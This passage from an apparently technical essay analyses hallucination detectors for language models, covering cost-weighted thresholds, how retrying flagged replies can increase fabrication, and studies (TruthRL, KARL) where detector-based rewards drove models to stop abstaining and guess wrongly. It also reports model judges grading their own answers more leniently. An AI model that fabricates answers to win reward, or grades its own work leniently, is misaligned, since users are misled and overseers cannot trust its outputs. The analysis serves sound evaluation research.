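Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, applied this method to a detector that measures how closely an answer matches its source, using embeddings, an entailment model and word-level similarity. The target was 95% recall:

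| Test set | Recall | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | 96.5% | 50.0% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |

Recall was close to the target on every set, but on HaluEval the detector flagged every sound answer, so the only answers it passed were hallucinations. When the target was lowered to 80%, it still flagged 90.2% of sound answers. The WikiBio figure is very uncertain because only about 8% of those texts were sound.

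On HaluEval, Sinha also tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge, without a conformal threshold, and an ensemble of entailment models built in the style of HALT-RAG. The cost rule gives a way to compare them. The table assumes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are hallucinations, and costs of 1 for a false positive and 9 for a miss:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 900 |
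| Similarity detector | 94.5% | 100% | 950 |
| Entailment ensemble | 93.2% | 57% | 574 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 67.0% | 7% | 360 |

The similarity detector has the highest recall, but its misses and false positives together result in more harm than having no detector. The judge misses a third of the hallucinations but still results in the least harm, unless a miss is more than about 17 times as harmful as a false positive, in which case the ensemble is better. These rates come from small samples, so the judge's false-positive rate could be anywhere from 3.4% to 13.7%.

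HALT-RAG itself did far better on HaluEval's question-answering items, where its published figures imply a false-positive rate below 2%. Goswami and Kurra trained it on HaluEval, so it may have learned features of that dataset's artificial hallucinations that Sinha's imitation could not use.

Some conformal methods instead limit the share of all questions for which a system shows a wrong answer. Terven and colleagues point out that this differs from the error rate among the answers shown. If the limit is 5% and the system answers only 10% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong.

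### What happens after the flag

The threshold rule gives every false positive the same weight, but flagging an honest "I don't know" can do almost no harm, or more harm than blocking a correct answer. If the system replaces flagged answers with a standard refusal, the user reads "No reliable answer is available" instead of "I don't know" and loses little except any explanation or partial answer that came with the abstention.

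If the system instead generates new replies until one passes, the detector can increase fabrication. Suppose that on questions a model can't answer, it abstains 80% of the time and fabricates 20% of the time. The detector passes 30% of abstentions and 50% of fabrications. Each attempt then has four possible outcomes:

| Reply | Passes | Flagged, so the system tries again |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 0.80 × 0.30 = 24% | 56% |
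| Fabrication | 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% | 10% |

Only 34% of attempts pass, and 10/34 of those, or 29%, are fabrications. Without the detector, 20% of the replies would have been fabricated.

In general, let φ be the share of replies that are fabrications, b the share of fabrications that pass, and a the share of abstentions that pass:

fabricated share of accepted replies = φb / (φb + (1 − φ)a)

This is greater than φ whenever b is greater than a. Retrying therefore increases fabrication whenever fabrications pass more often than abstentions, which means the abstention false-positive rate is higher than recall. If the model sometimes gives correct answers too, fabrication rises when fabrications pass more often than the model's replies do on average.

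Limiting the number of attempts reduces the damage. If the system gives a standard refusal after the last failed attempt, the user in this example receives a fabrication 10% of the time with one attempt, 16.6% with two and 21.0% with three, which is worse than having no detector.

Even a detector that passes abstentions more often than fabrications reduces fabrication less when flagged replies are retried than when they are replaced with a refusal. If it passes 60% of abstentions and 20% of fabrications, 7.7% of final replies would be fabricated with unlimited retries, compared with 4% with refusals.

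Retries help with questions the model sometimes answers correctly, but they soon stop helping. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write code repeatedly until it passed a basic set of tests, then checked it with a fuller set. Correct code earned 1 point, while wrong code that had passed the basic tests lost between 0 and 8 points. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below 10. With a weak model and a large penalty, it could be zero. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and the code that finally passes on hard problems is more likely to be wrong. The experiment had no equivalent of "I don't know", so it doesn't measure how often retries replace honest abstentions.

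For questions that the model can't answer, the decision rule changes when a flag triggers a retry. Passing a reply has an expected loss of 9 × p, and flagging it has an expected loss of 9 times the probability that its replacement will be fabricated. A retry is therefore worthwhile only if the current reply is more likely to be fabricated than its replacement. In the first example, flagging an honest abstention leads to a fabrication 29% of the time, for an average loss of 2.6, which is more than the loss from blocking a correct answer.

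### When the verdict is a training reward

Suppose a detector supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, and an answer earns 1 if the detector passes it and 0 if the detector flags it. The expected rewards are:

- for an abstention: 1 − abstention false-positive rate
- for a guess that is certain to be wrong: 1 − recall

If the abstention false-positive rate is higher than recall, the model gets more reward for an answer that is certain to be fabricated than for an honest abstention. The same condition applies to retries. But a perfect detector would pass every "I don't know", so a model that never answered anything would get the maximum reward. Correct answers therefore need a reward of their own.

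Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two reward schemes. The binary scheme gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, while the ternary scheme gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A language model with access to the reference answers assigned the verdicts. *KARL* repeated the comparison with a different set of questions, with a binary scheme that gave 0 instead of −1. Both trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer from memory:

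| Questions | Reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (*TruthRL*) | Before training | 40.1% | 15.4% | 44.5% |
| | Binary | 42.8% | 0% | 57.2% |
| | Ternary | 38.7% | 45.0% | 16.3% |
| Natural Questions (*KARL*) | Before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| | Binary | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| | Ternary | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| | Adaptive | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The binary reward eliminated abstention on both CRAG and Natural Questions. On CRAG, wrong answers rose by 12.7 points and correct answers by 2.7. On Natural Questions, binary training also improved the model's recall of facts, so wrong answers fell, but they were still almost four times as common as under the ternary reward.

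*KARL* introduces the adaptive reward, which scores an abstention by comparing several of the model's answers to the same question. The abstention gets −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any of those answers is correct, and +1 if none is. The first stage of training applies the binary reward to half of the data to keep the model from abstaining on everything. Compared with the ternary reward, this method recovered 7.8 points of correct answers and added 5.2 points of wrong ones. When the first stage used only the binary reward, the model never abstained again, because it produced no abstentions for the second stage to reward.

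*KARL*'s rule counts a lucky guess as knowledge. If a model has a 10% chance of being right and gives eight answers, at least one will be correct 57% of the time, and the reward then penalizes any honest abstentions among the others.

The size of the reward for abstaining sets a threshold. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an answer that has a chance q of being right earns 2q − 1 on average. If abstaining earns A, the model should answer only when q is greater than (1 + A)/2. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method in which the user states a risk level t and abstaining earns 2t − 1, which makes the threshold exactly t. Wei and colleagues tried three rewards on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents:

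| Reward for abstaining | Threshold in theory | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points but also reduced correct answers by 6.1 points, which is worthwhile only if the harm of a wrong answer is at least 1.7 times the benefit of a correct one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

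The judge's errors also shift the threshold. Suppose abstaining should earn 0, but the judge mistakes 40% of abstentions for wrong answers. Abstaining then earns −0.4 on average, so the model should guess whenever its chance of being right is above 30% instead of 50%. Rejecting correct answers raises the threshold. If the judge rejects at least half of them, the model can never gain by answering. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a simple rule-based one, the trained model abstained on 96.4% of questions and got virtually none right. They don't report the rule's error rates, but a rule that rejected most correct answers would produce this result.

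Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with four versions of a penalised reward, but the differences between the versions were inconsistent across three repeats. This may be because only reward differences within a group of answers affect training. If every answer in the group attempts the question, a higher penalty for answering lowers all the rewards equally and cancels out. In earlier runs with three models and two datasets, however, a reward that distinguished errors from abstentions beat the binary reward in all six comparisons.

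### Routing abstentions past the detector

A system can recognise abstentions first and send only the other replies to the detector, so that abstentions aren't counted as hallucinations. In *Beyond Component Strength* (Krishnan, 2025), several versions of a question-answering system replied "I don't have enough information" to the same ten of 25 questions. One verifier labelled these replies "abstained", while a stricter one labelled them "unsupported". The version with the stricter verifier therefore appeared to hallucinate on 40% of questions, although it had fabricated nothing.

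The study's main result may have the same problem. Krishnan reports that the full system reduced abstention from 40% to 2%, but the full system also used the stricter verifier and had an apparent hallucination rate of 40%. Some of the missing abstentions may have been labeled as hallucinations.

Routing is only as good as the program that recognises abstentions. Suppose the detector flags 80% of hallucinations and 40% of abstentions, and a model produces 100 hallucinations and 200 abstentions. The router correctly diverts 95% of the abstentions, but also 5% of the hallucinations, such as invented dates that follow "I don't know, but":

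| | Abstentions flagged | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Without routing | 80 | 20 |
| With routing | 4 | 24 |

If the penalty for a miss is 9, the four extra misses add 36, so routing is worthwhile only if the penalty for flagging an abstention is more than 36/76, or 0.47. Routing would clearly improve a system that retries, where that penalty was 2.6 in the earlier example, but it would be a net loss in one that only replaces "I don't know" with a standard refusal.

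A stricter router would let a reply skip the detector only if it contains nothing but an abstention, such as "I don't know." It would still send "The article does not give the date" to the detector, because that statement could be false.

### Separate thresholds

The operator can give abstentions a higher threshold instead of exempting them, and can use the conformal method to limit false positives. For example, given scores for 99 justified abstentions, flagging only abstentions that score above the fifth-highest gives a false-positive rate of at most 5% on average for justified abstentions. Answers, whether correct or hallucinated, keep their own threshold.

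This still requires a program that recognises abstentions, and enough labelled examples of each kind. It can catch false denials only if the detector gives them higher scores than true ones. If the detector scores both the same, a higher threshold will reduce flags on both equally.

### A verdict of "cannot tell"

A detector with a third verdict can pass uncertain cases to a person. If a review costs d and always gives the right answer, the cost rule gives two thresholds:

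- pass if p is below d / cost of a miss
- flag if p is above 1 − d / cost of a false positive
- review anything in between

If flagging a correct answer costs 1, passing a fabrication costs 9 and a review costs 0.5, the system passes answers whose probability of fabrication is below 0.056, flags those above 0.5 and sends the rest to a reviewer. If a review costs more than 0.9, no answer is worth reviewing.

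Goswami and Kurra withheld a verdict on roughly the least certain 10% of cases. Precision on summaries rose from 71.2% to 79.8%, but the published F1 implies that recall fell from 85% to 77%. Part of the gain may therefore come from flagging fewer borderline hallucinations, and withholding a verdict on those helps only if someone reviews them.

Simply allowing a judge to answer "cannot tell" may have little effect. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked physicians and nine language models to grade 19,000 medical answers as correct or incorrect, or to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, and two of the most accurate, Gemini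 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never did. The other two abstained on 4.2% and 6.4% of answers, at similar rates on easy and hard questions, and agreed least with the physicians. If the judge's scores are calibrated, using a band of uncertain scores to assign "cannot tell" is therefore likely to work better than letting the judge decide when to abstain.

The threshold may also need to depend on which model wrote the answers. Four of the five models that graded their own answers were 8 to 16 percentage points more lenient than judges from other model families. A threshold set on other models' answers could miss more of the judge's own errors.

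Human review has limits too. Philipp and colleagues assigned two physicians to each question in the main part of the study, and 15% of the answers had no majority verdict after both had rated them. A third physician settled most of these cases, and d should include the cost of that extra review.
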